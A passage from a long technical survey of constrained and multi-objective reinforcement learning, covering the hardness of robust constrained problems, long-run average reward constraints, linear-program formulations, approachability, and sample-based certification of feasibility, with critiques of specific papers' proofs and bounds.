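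No other efficient algorithm can solve all such problems unless P = NP. The 2026 paper proves that even deciding whether a robust constrained problem has a feasible stationary policy is NP-hard. This remains true when the worst case can vary independently for each state-action pair, an assumption that makes robust problems with a single cost function tractable. In the max-min form, finding a policy within $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$ of the optimum is also NP-hard. At $\gamma=0.9$ this margin is about 0.37, again with total costs of up to 10. The hard cases have finitely many models, and a given policy's worst-case cost is easy to compute, so the difficulty lies in choosing the policy.

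With a single transition model, the original claim is correct. Returns aren't concave in the action probabilities, but Kitamura and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the max-min objective is globally optimal if the starting distribution gives every state a positive probability. Projected gradient descent then finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal stationary policy for each target without averaging earlier policies. The guarantee also covers some robust problems, such as those where every policy has a unique worst transition model. The bound on the number of updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ and contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$, so it is of little use for estimating actual training times.

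### The cost of bisection

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, measured how long the repeated games take. They ran EpiRC-PGS with ten rounds of bisection and 100 policy updates per round. On four small environments, it took 1.9 to 6.0 times as long as their own method, RNPG. On a set of random processes, RNPG took 78 seconds, while EpiRC-PGS took 290 seconds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 453 at $\gamma=0.995$. They claim RNPG is at least three times as fast at $\gamma=0.995$, but in one of the four environments it was 2.8 times as fast. Ten rounds of bisection narrow the target to within about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.9$, but only to within about 0.2 at $\gamma=0.995$.

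They also argue that bisection works only with perfect estimates of the returns. Bounded errors are less harmful than that. In the 2024 paper, Kitamura and colleagues show that after $K$ rounds the final policy's error is at most

$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{1}{2^K(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the solver's error in each game and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ the error in the estimated returns. The erratum doesn't affect this bound, which assumes a good solver without saying how to build one. In a large environment, however, both errors may be large.

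RNPG replaces bisection with a single game. It minimises whichever is larger, the primary cost divided by a constant $\Lambda$ or the worst constraint violation. A large $\Lambda$ puts more weight on violations, but in the one-state problem $\Lambda=20$ still gives $x=10/21\approx0.476$, which violates the constraint by 0.024.

To obtain a feasible policy, Ganguly and colleagues tighten the constraints by a margin $\xi$ and assume that the optimal policy satisfies the original constraints with margin $\xi$. With known dynamics, this assumption excludes every problem in which the constraints reduce the achievable primary return. If the best feasible policy had a positive margin on every constraint, mixing in a little of the unconstrained optimum would keep it feasible and increase its primary return. In the one-state problem, the optimal policy has no margin.

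Without this assumption, they claim to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and feasible after about $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations, given a way to compute worst-case returns. Those returns are easy to compute in the 2026 paper's hard cases, so the claim can't hold for all of these cases unless P = NP or some other assumption excludes them.

RRPO also avoids bisection, but it has an error that more training can't remove. After $T$ updates, its error bound is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between any two models in the set. An earlier version of the paper omitted the second term, and the mistake was found during open peer review. Ma and colleagues trained RRPO and CRPO in a grid world where the agent never slipped, then tested them with random slips. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the constraint when the agent slips,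 while RRPO learned a longer path that remained safe.

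## Constraints on long-run average reward

A discounted return gives most of its weight to the start of a run. A communication network may run for years, and its operator cares about the average delay over all that time. The score for objective $j$ is then the long-run average

$$g_j(\pi)=\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}r^j(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

with the threshold already subtracted from every reward. The formula uses a lower limit because a policy with memory can make the average swing forever, for example by alternating between two behaviours for stretches that double in length. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, uses the matching definition for costs: a policy is feasible if the upper limit of its average cost stays within the bound.

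The value of the game is now $v=\sup_\pi\min_j g_j(\pi)$. The first two steps of the feasibility proof still hold, but the third requires a policy that attains this supremum. Such a policy may not exist, because long-run averages, unlike discounted returns, can jump when the policy changes slightly. This matters only when $v=0$, because a positive value still shows that the constraints can be satisfied and a negative value still shows that they cannot.

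### Recurrent classes

Under a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent, once inside, never leaves and keeps revisiting. All other states are transient, and the agent eventually leaves them for good. The long-run average depends only on the recurrent class the agent ends up in, because a finite initial period doesn't affect it.

A decision process is unichain if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. It is multichain if some stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes. It is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A process can be both communicating and multichain. The terms vary between papers. For example, Gattami and colleagues call a process unichain only if the agent can reach every state from every other state under every policy.

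For average rewards, they assume instead that some state $s^*$ is recurrent under every stationary policy, and say this makes the average independent of the starting state. Taken literally, the assumption is too weak. In a process with two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, both states are recurrent under every policy, yet the average depends on which one the agent starts in. They need to assume that the agent reaches $s^*$ from every starting state under every stationary policy.

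Every recurrent class must then contain $s^*$, so there is only one such class. The long-run fractions of time spent in each state form the only solution $\mu$ of $\mu^\top=\mu^\top P_\pi$ whose entries sum to one, and this solution varies continuously with the policy. The long-run average rewards are therefore continuous in the policy, some stationary policy attains the maximum, and the whole feasibility proof holds.

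### A value that no stationary policy reaches

Without the assumption, two states are enough to break the proof. In each of the states X and Y, the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying in X pays $(1,0)$, staying in Y pays $(0,1)$, moving pays nothing, and both thresholds are $1/2$. Suppose the agent starts in X and follows a stationary policy that moves with probability $a$ from X and $b$ from Y. If both are positive, its averages before subtracting the thresholds are

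$$\frac{b(1-a)}{a+b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a(1-b)}{a+b}.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the two average rewards add up to $1-2ab/(a+b)$, which is less than 1, so at least one is below its threshold of $1/2$. With $a=b=\varepsilon$, both averages are $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and the worst margin is $-\varepsilon/2$. This margin approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but at $\varepsilon=0$ the agent never leaves X and the worst margin drops to $-1/2$. If only one of the two probabilities is zero, the agent eventually stays in one state forever, and the worst margin is again $-1/2$. The game over stationary policies therefore has value zero, but no stationary policy is feasible.

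An agent that chooses X or Y by a fair coin toss at the start and then stays there has an expected average of $1/2$ on both rewards, so it is feasible. A stationary policy could match this mixture's discounted returns. At $\gamma=0.99$, it would leave X with a probability of about 0.0099 per step and never return. But in the long run, this policy always ends up in Y and averages $(0,1)$.

The gap is larger if the agent can't move back from Y. An agent that starts in X and follows any stationary policy then has an average reward of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. With both thresholds at 0.4, the stationary game has value $-0.4$, although the coin toss still meets both constraints with a margin of 0.1.

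The recurrence assumption excludes both versions. Under the policy "always stay", the agent never leaves the state it starts in, so neither X nor Y can serve as $s^*$.

### The linear program

For a unichain process, the average-reward game is a linear program in the long-run shares of time $x(s,a)$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r^j(s,a)\ \ge\ t\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,J,\\ & \sum_a x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,P(s',a',s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\ & \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1,\quad x\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

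The starting distribution and the discount factor have disappeared. As before, dividing $x(s,a)$ by the state's total share gives the policy.

In a multichain process, the program also has to track which recurrent classes the agent can reach from its start. A version that goes back to work by Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg in 1979 adds variables $y(s,a)\ge0$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before it settles into its permanent behaviour:

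$$\sum_a x(s,a)+\sum_a y(s,a)=\beta(s)+\sum_{s',a'}y(s',a')\,P(s',a',s).$$

Here $\sum_a x(s,a)$ is also the probability that the agent settles when it is in state $s$. In the example with X and Y, the solution has $x=1/2$ for staying in each state and $y=1/2$ for moving from X to Y. Dividing $x$ by the state totals would give "always stay" and omit the coin toss, which is represented by $y$. The agent therefore has to remember whether it has settled.

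### Averages over runs and within a run

The coin toss meets the constraints only in expectation. Each run averages $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and misses one threshold by $1/2$. Expected averages can also hide violations in individual runs when no better policy exists. If an agent chooses with equal probability between two absorbing states that pay $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ forever, both expected averages are zero, but every run averages $-1$ on one objective.

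*Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) calls these the expectation and satisfaction objectives. In its example, each user of a file server has a 20% chance of a 2,000 kB/s connection and an 80% chance of a 20 kB/s one. The operator can reasonably look at the mean of 416 kB/s, but a single user who wants at least 1,500 kB/s cares about the 20% chance of getting the faster connection.

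If a stationary policy has only one recurrent class, the average of each run converges to the expected average with probability 1, and the two objectives agree. In general they require different policies:

| | Expected average | Average of each run, with a given probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | finite memory and randomisation | infinite memory in general |
| Solution within any $\varepsilon>0$ | may still need memory | randomised stationary policy |
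| Time to decide feasibility | polynomial | polynomial |

The version with no way back from Y shows why even an approximate solution may need memory when the constraint is on the expected average. Brázdil and colleagues corrected an earlier paper's claim that stationary policies were enough.

The original version shows why a constraint on every run may need infinite memory. To average $1/2$ on both rewards, a run has to keep visiting both states while the fraction of steps spent moving tends to 0. An agent with finite memory that keeps switching does so at a positive rate, and it forgoes a reward on every move. An agent that stays in one state for 1 step, then in the other for 2, then in the first for 3, and so on moves only about $\sqrt{2T}$ times in $T$ steps, so both averages approach $1/2$ in every run. This strategy needs no randomisation, but the agent has to count to ever larger numbers.

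Brázdil and colleagues also prove that policies with memory can achieve every limit of achievable averages. Therefore, if the agent may use memory, some policy attains the maximum in the game, and the feasibility test is valid for every finite process, without any recurrence assumption.

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2017) combines the two objectives in a single linear program. For example, an investor might maximise expected long-run profit while keeping a run's average non-negative with probability at least 95%. The investor's strategy can require both memory and randomisation, even though there is only one reward.

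With several rewards, feasibility can depend on whether the same runs must meet all the thresholds. In the example with two absorbing states, each objective is non-negative in half of the runs, but no run is non-negative on both. It is therefore feasible to require a probability of $1/2$ for each objective separately, but not to require any positive probability for both together. The algorithms of Chatterjee and colleagues take time polynomial in the size of the process. The time is also polynomial in the number of rewards, unless each reward has its own probability requirement below 1, in which case it is exponential in that number.

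### Q-learning with relative values

Gattami and colleagues also extend their Q-learning method to average rewards. Undiscounted totals can grow without limit, so the table stores relative values. For a fixed policy, each objective $o$ has an average $v(o)$ and relative values $H(s,o)$ such that

$$H(s,o)+v(o)=\mathbf{E}\bigl[r^o(s,a)+H(s_+,o)\bigr].$$

The difference $H(s,o)-H(s',o)$ measures how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ instead of $s'$. Adding a constant to all values for one objective leaves the equation true, so only differences within an objective have a meaning. The corresponding table entry is

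$$Q(s,a,o)=r^o(s,a)-v(o)+\mathbf{E}\,H(s_+,o).$$

(The preprint prints the opposite sign for $v(o)$, which contradicts its own update rule.)

As in the discounted version, the agent chooses the lottery over actions with the highest minimum expected entry, but this rule fails here because it compares relative values across objectives, and subtracting $v(o)$ removes the averages that the agent should compare. In the two-by-two table from the first section, suppose the agent always takes action 1, so that $v=(1,-1)$. With both relative values set to zero, action 1 has entries $(0,0)$ and action 2 has entries $(-2,2)$. Any chance of taking action 2 lowers the worst entry, so the rule keeps "always action 1", which loses 1 per step on objective 2. By the same calculation, if the agent starts with any other lottery over the two actions, the rule keeps that lottery too.

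Other constants produce different errors. For example, the fair coin is the correct policy, but adding 1 to its relative value for objective 1 changes the entries to $(2,-1)$ for action 1 and $(0,1)$ for action 2. The rule then takes action 1 with probability $1/4$, which gives averages of $-1/2$ and $1/2$.

The update rule doesn't estimate each $v(o)$ separately. It subtracts a single number $f(Q)$, such as the mean of all table entries. In the convergence proof, the expected update target before this subtraction is

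$$(\mathbf{T}Q)(s,a,o)=\sum_{s_+}P(s,a,s_+)\max_\pi\min_{o'}\Bigl(r^{o'}(s,a)+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_+)\,Q(s_+,a',o')\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $o$, so at a fixed point the entries of $Q$ are the same for every objective. The equation then becomes the one for ordinary average-reward Q-learning with the single reward $\min_j r^j(s,a)$. In the two-by-two example this reward is $-1$ for both actions, so $f(Q)=-1$, although the game value is zero. A non-negative $f(Q)$ would still prove that a feasible policy exists, since a policy whose worst reward at each step averages at least zero meets every constraint. A negative $f(Q)$ is inconclusive. All the published simulations use discounted rewards, so they don't test this rule.

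Holding the weights fixed and adjusting them only in an outer search avoids the problem, as it does for discounted returns. With one combined reward, the unknown constant is the same for all actions, so it doesn't affect which action is chosen.

### Steering the running average

David Blackwell's theory of approachability, published in 1956, concerns the average within a run. In each round of a repeated game, the agent receives a vector of payoffs. It tries to make the running average approach a convex target set, whatever its opponent does. When the average is outside the set, the agent finds the nearest point of the set and the hyperplane through that point that separates the average from the set. It then chooses its action at random, with probabilities that put the expected payoff on the target's side of the hyperplane against every move by the opponent. If such probabilities always exist,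 the distance to the target shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

For constraints, the target is the set of vectors with no negative entry, and the separating direction weights each objective in proportion to its current shortfall. In the two-by-two example, taking action 1 brings the average to $(1,-1)$. All the weight then goes to objective 2, so the agent takes action 2 and the average returns to zero. If the agent continues this way, both averages are within $1/T$ of zero after $T$ steps in every run.

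Shie Mannor and Nahum Shimkin extended this idea to processes with many states in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A policy takes time to reach its long-run average reward, so the agent can't usefully change direction at every step. Instead, it learns policies for several directions with ordinary single-reward algorithms, follows one policy until the process returns to a fixed recurrent state, and then chooses a direction again. ApproPO uses similar geometry but changes its weights between training rounds.

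In the example with X and Y, switching too often lowers both average rewards. Suppose the agent moves whenever the total reward from its current state exceeds the other total by $k$. It then makes one unrewarded move for every $2k$ rewarded steps, so each reward averages $k/(2k+1)$, which is $1/3$ for $k=1$ and about 0.476 for $k=10$. With the two absorbing states, steering fails because the agent can't leave the state it has chosen. Mannor and Shimkin therefore impose recurrence conditions throughout.

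### How fast an agent can learn

How well an agent satisfies constraints during learning depends on how violations are counted. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which concerns discounted returns, distinguishes soft violation, where surpluses offset shortfalls, from hard violation, which counts only the shortfalls. An agent that alternates between policies with returns $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ has no soft violation after an even number of episodes, but its hard violation on each objective grows by 1 every two episodes.

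*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Lagrangian method with parameterised policies, such as neural networks. It proves that after $T$ steps in the environment, the average loss of reward and the constraint violation are both of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can reduce the loss of reward faster in general. The best previous rate for such policies was $1/T^{1/5}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 takes ten thousand steps at the new rate and ten billion at the old one.

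The result assumes that the agent knows the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution over states is close to its long-run limit, whatever the starting state. If the agent doesn't know it, the rate is $1/T^{0.5-\epsilon}$, but only once $T$ exceeds roughly the mixing time to the power $2/\epsilon$. For example, with a mixing time of 10 and $\epsilon=0.1$, $T$ must exceed roughly $10^{20}$ steps.

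The algorithm estimates averages from dependent data by collecting stretches of data of random length, most of them short and a few very long. Combining them gives almost the accuracy of long stretches, while the average length grows only logarithmically with the maximum length.

Xu and colleagues also assume that every policy eventually visits all states without a fixed period and that the constraint has slack. The example with X and Y violates both assumptions. Its stationary policies switch less often as they approach the optimum, so their mixing times grow without limit.

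### ACPO

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) adapts CPO, the method described earlier that solves a small constrained problem at every update. CPO's theory can't be applied directly with $\gamma$ close to 1, because its lower bound on the improvement from an update contains a penalty that grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even when converted to reward per step. ACPO therefore keeps the form of CPO's update but predicts the update's effects from relative values instead of discounted returns.

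According to the accompanying theory, when the policy changes, the long-run shares of time in each state are supposed to shift by at most $\sigma^*$ times the average change in action probabilities. Here $\sigma^*$ is the largest value of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ over all policies and all eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the transition matrix other than the leading one.

An original calculation with two states shows that this bound is too small. In each state, a slow action switches states with probability 0.01 and a fast action with probability 0.5. The largest $\lambda$ is 0.98, so $\sigma^*\approx7.1$. An agent that always takes the slow action spends half its time in each state. If it instead takes the fast action 5% of the time in the first state, the average change in action probabilities is 0.025, and the bound limits the shift in the share of time spent in each state to 0.18. The agent actually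 spends 77.5% of its time in the second state, a shift of 0.275. In this example, the correct factor is $1/(1-\lambda)=50$. The proof of ACPO's published limit on constraint violations relies on the smaller factor, so it fails. ACPO's update rule doesn't use this factor and is unaffected.

The evidence for ACPO is therefore mainly experimental. In one task, a simulated agent collects green balls and must avoid red ones. With a point-shaped agent, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than that of PCPO, a variant of CPO. With a four-legged robot, the gains were 41.1% and 61.5%. ACPO came close to satisfying the constraint in this task, but it violated the constraint more in two traffic tasks with larger state spaces. Agnihotri and colleagues used five training runs per task and only one constraint, although the method allows several.

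The experiments compared average rewards over 1,000 steps, and CPO and PCPO used $\gamma=0.999$. At that discount factor, a reward 1,000 steps ahead still has 37% of its full weight. The gains may therefore come partly from differences in how the methods estimate values or recover from violations, rather than only from the switch to average rewards. Two other comparison methods combined reward and cost with a fixed weight. In three of the tasks, no fixed weight satisfied the constraint, so a method that adjusts the weight during training would have been a stronger comparison.

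## Certifying feasibility from sampled data

Most of the tests in earlier sections need a policy's exact returns or the true transition probabilities. A learning agent has only estimates of these, and it needs far more data to prove that a problem is infeasible than to prove that it is feasible. To prove feasibility, it is enough to find one policy that passes a test on every objective, while proving infeasibility requires weights on the objectives and an upper bound, below zero, on the weighted return of every policy.

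A failed training run does not prove whether the problem is feasible. Suppose training in the three-action example ends with the policy "always action 1". This policy violates two constraints at $c=0.3$, where the problem is feasible, and also at $c=0.4$, where it is infeasible, so the run alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Testing one policy

Suppose that the designer runs a fixed policy $n$ times independently and that its return on each objective lies in an interval of width $B$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, the average on one objective is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. With $J$ objectives, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most $J$ times as large. Setting this to a tolerated error probability $\alpha$ and solving for $n$ gives

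$$n\ \ge\ \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2J}{\alpha}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, returns lie between 0 and 10. Estimating three expected returns to within 0.5 with 95% confidence takes $200\ln 120 \approx 958$ runs. Estimating them to within 0.05 takes a hundred times as many.

If all three averages exceed their thresholds by at least 0.5, the policy is feasible with 95% confidence. For this claim alone, 600 runs are enough, regardless of the number of objectives. An infeasible policy violates at least one constraint, and it can pass this test only if the average for that objective overestimates the true value by at least 0.5, which has probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/B^2}$. Margins as small as the sampling error, like those in the queue experiment, don't establish whether a policy is feasible.

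Discounted runs never end, so the designer has to cut them off after $K$ steps. The missing part of the return is at most $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$, which falls below 0.05 after 51 steps at $\gamma=0.9$ and after 757 at $\gamma=0.99$. If the constraint sets a minimum for a non-negative reward, cutting runs short only lowers the average, so a policy that passes is still feasible. If it sets a maximum for a cost, the designer has to add $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$ to the average.

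Another option is to end each run at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, and add up the rewards without discounting. This total has the correct expected value, with no truncation error, but it has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply.

### Testing the policy that looked best

Repeated play produces many policies, and if the designer evaluates them all and reports the best result, that result will tend to be too high. Suppose that 100 policies all fall short of a single threshold by 0.1, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then about 0.25 too high on average, so the selected policy appears to exceed the threshold by about 0.15. The formula above doesn't apply to this policy, because the designer chose it partly because its estimation error happened to be favorable.

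The remedy is to choose a policy and then test it on fresh runs. With three objectives, this takes 958 new runs of the chosen policy. Using the original data instead would require a bound that holds for all 100 policies at once, which means replacing $J$ with $100J$ and running every policy 1,879 times.

If the chosen policy fails, the designer can test another one, but each extra test adds a chance of a false pass. If the first test has an error probability of at most $\alpha/2$, the second at most $\alpha/4$ and so on, their sum stays below $\alpha$.

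### Proving infeasibility from samples

Checking an infeasibility certificate with weights $w$ and numbers $u(s)$ requires the expected value of $u$ at the next state for every state-action pair. A designer who has a simulator can estimate these expectations from samples, using one batch to choose $w$ and $u$ and a fresh batch to test them.

Suppose that the inequalities hold with averages in place of the true expectations and that no average is more than $e$ too low. Adding $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ to every $u(s)$ then makes them hold for the true expectations. Every policy's combined return is therefore at most

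$$\sum_s\beta(s)\,u(s)+\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The problem is infeasible if this is negative. At $\gamma=0.9$, keeping the second term to 0.5 requires $e\approx0.056$. For a process with 100 states and 4 actions, where the values of $u$ span a range of 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 146,000 samples per state-action pair at 95% confidence, or 58 million in total. By comparison, 958 runs of 51 steps produce fewer than 50,000 samples.

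The simple bound overstates the difference between judging one policy and ruling out all policies, but the difference is real. The designer can judge a policy from its own runs alone. To rule out all policies, the designer also has to know about actions that no tested policy takes, because one of them might lead to a state with high rewards on every objective.

### Why exact feasibility costs more

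Learning a good feasible policy is also harder than learning one that may violate the constraints slightly. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in a single step. The safe action earns no primary reward and meets the constraint by a margin $\zeta$. The other action earns a primary reward of 1 and meets the constraint exactly, but the agent knows its margin only to within $e$. To be sure of meeting the constraint, the agent has to assume that the second action's margin is $-e$ and take the safe action with probability at least $e/(\zeta+e)$.

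With $e=0.001$, this precaution reduces the reward by 0.1% if $\zeta=1$ but by 9% if $\zeta=0.01$. Reducing the 9% loss to 1% requires an error of about 0.0001, which takes a hundred times as many samples. An agent that is allowed to violate the constraint by 0.001 can simply take the second action.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measure this difference for discounted problems with one constraint. Their agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. It draws the same number of samples for every pair, builds an estimated model and solves the constrained problem in that model by repeated play with a Lagrange multiplier. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of samples is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

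$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (violation up to }\varepsilon)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ (no violation)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of primary reward and $\zeta$ is the slack. The first bound is the same as for problems without constraints.

The second bound follows from the first and a limit on the optimal multiplier. As the section on constrained maximisation showed, this multiplier is at most the range of primary returns divided by the slack, here $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. An error $e$ in the constraint return can therefore lower the primary return by up to $e/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, $e$ must be at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and substituting this for $\varepsilon$ in the first bound gives the second. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst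 case no algorithm can do much better.

The strict bound is larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the slack. At $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is 100 for a slack of 1 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.1. The algorithm takes the slack as an input, but the agent can estimate it to within a factor of two from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ further samples.

To avoid any violation, the algorithm tightens the constraint in the estimated model by a small fraction of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, enough to cover the estimation error. Using the same samples to find and evaluate policies also introduces selection bias. Vaswani and colleagues restrict the multiplier to a finite grid and add small random amounts to the rewards, which makes the best action in each state clearly better than the rest and lets them bound the error for every multiplier on the grid at once. The guarantee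 holds with high probability and applies to the final mixed policy.

Later papers extend these results:

- *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several constraints, with the value of the max-min game as the slack.
- *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) replaces the simulator with episodes of $H$ steps, so the agent has to reach each state by its own actions. The bounds become $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, again for a mixed policy.
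- For long-run averages, Wei and colleagues solve a discounted problem with $1-\gamma=\varepsilon\zeta/(128\,C)$, where $C$ depends on how slowly the process settles. At $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.1$, the discount factor is within 0.000008 of 1. The strict bound again grows as $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

### Tightening constraints with old data

An agent with a fixed data set can't collect more samples where its estimates are poor. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, and that the data cover the situations an optimal policy would lead to. It scales returns to between 0 and 1 and assumes a known slack $\varphi$. To meet the constraints exactly, it raises every threshold by $\varphi\varepsilon$ and caps the sum of the multipliers at $4/\varphi$.

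The proof compares the algorithm's output with the first section's mixture of optimal policies for the original thresholds and for thresholds raised by $\varphi$. With probability $\varepsilon$ for the stricter policy, this mixture meets the thresholds that the algorithm uses. Suppose that the output nevertheless violates an original constraint by $x>0$:

1. The output misses the raised threshold by $x+\varphi\varepsilon$. An opponent that puts the full multiplier on this constraint imposes a penalty of $4x/\varphi+4\varepsilon$.
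2. The algorithm solves the Lagrangian game to within $\varepsilon$, so even after this penalty the output can score at most $\varepsilon$ less than the mixture. Its primary return must be higher than the mixture's by at least $4x/\varphi+3\varepsilon$.
3. Duality limits how much primary return a policy can gain by violating constraints. Here the output can exceed the mixture by at most $x/\varphi+2\varepsilon$.

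The last two statements contradict each other, so the output violates no constraint. The guarantee applies to the final mixed policy and holds with high probability, as in Vaswani et al.

The bound on the size of the data set grows as $d^3/((1-\gamma)^2\varphi^2\varepsilon^2)$, multiplied by the square of a constant that measures how well the data cover the comparison policies. Exact feasibility requires the data to cover both policies in the mixture, which is hard to check because the designer doesn't know either policy in advance. The method also can't test whether the problem is feasible, because it assumes positive slack.

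### Exploring once for many constraints

A designer may want to collect data before settling on the constraints. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two steps. The agent first explores without using rewards, until its data are good enough to find a near-optimal policy for every weighted combination of $J$ reward functions. Once the designer specifies a target set for the returns, the agent solves the game by repeated play, as ApproPO does, but plans each policy from the stored data instead of training in the environment.

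The agent runs each planned policy for one episode to measure its returns. This measurement is very noisy, but the noise averages out over the rounds. For episodes of $H$ steps, exploration takes about $\min(J,S)\,H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A new target set requires more of these one-episode measurements but no new exploration. To maximise a reward as well, the agent bisects on the target.

With high probability, the distance between the final mixture's returns and the target set is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest distance that any policy can achieve. The guarantee doesn't assume that the problem is feasible, so it can also be used to test feasibility. If fresh runs show that the mixture is more than $\varepsilon$ away from the set, no policy can reach the set. The mixture may be slightly outside the set even when the problem is feasible, so a designer who wants to prove feasibility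 should raise the thresholds before planning. If the slack is large enough, the mixture then meets the original constraints with a margin that fresh runs can confirm.

### Zero violation during learning

None of these guarantees limits violations while the agent is learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes meets the constraints. These constraints limit either the expected total cost of an episode or the expected cost at a given step. The agent has to know a policy that meets every constraint with some margin, and has to know that policy's costs.

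In each episode, the agent computes a promising new policy and an upper bound $\bar c$ on its expected cost. If $\bar c$ exceeds the limit $\tau$, the agent runs the known safe policy, with cost $c^\dagger$, with probability

$$\psi=\frac{\bar c-\tau}{\bar c-c^\dagger}.$$

Suppose the cost limit is 1, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.5, and the upper bound on the new policy's expected cost is 3. The agent runs the safe policy with probability $2/2.5=0.8$, which keeps the expected cost at or below $0.8\cdot0.5+0.2\cdot3=1$. Once more data reduce the upper bound to 1.2, this probability drops to about 0.29. With several constraints, the agent uses the highest probability that any of them requires.

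"Every executed policy" refers to this mixed policy, not to the policy that the agent draws from it, which may be infeasible. In the example, the agent follows the new policy in a fifth of such episodes, and that policy's own expected cost may be as high as 3. The guarantee is still stronger than a bound on the average over training, because it applies to the mixed policy in each episode.

This caution requires more episodes when the safe policy's margin is smaller. The main term in the error bound after $T$ episodes is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and to the inverse square of the margin. Halving the margin therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same error bound by 16, whereas halving the slack only quadruples the strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues.

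The final output is a single policy, found by averaging the occupancy measures of all executed policies. Computing this average requires the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can instead use the equivalent mixed policy, or estimate the single policy and test it on fresh runs.

If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can first run that policy until it has established the margin by which the policy satisfies the constraints. With three single-step constraints, a margin of 0.1, 100,000 planned episodes and an error probability of 5%, this takes at most about 13,600 episodes.

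### Tests that stop by themselves

If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, Li and colleagues let it search for one by repeated play. One learning rule picks a policy for each episode, and another sets weights on the constraints. The search stops when the total observed margin on every constraint exceeds a bound that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of episodes. With high probability, a mixture of all policies tried so far then meets every constraint strictly. The agent may violate constraints during the search, but the limit on total violation doesn't grow with the length of later training.

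This stopping rule is a statistical certificate of feasibility. It has no selection bias because the agent chooses each policy before running the episode that measures it. With $J$ limits on total cost and a game value of $v>0$, the search takes on the order of $(H^4S^2A+JH^2)/v^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

*Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade et al., 2024) studies a simpler problem without states. The agent picks a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and observes a noisy version of $Ax$ for an unknown matrix $A$. It must decide whether some permitted $x$ makes every entry of $Ax$ non-negative, which again depends on the sign of a max-min value. If this value differs from zero by $\Gamma$, the paper's test needs about $d^2/\Gamma^2$ observations, and every reliable test needs at least about $d/\Gamma^2$ in the worst case.

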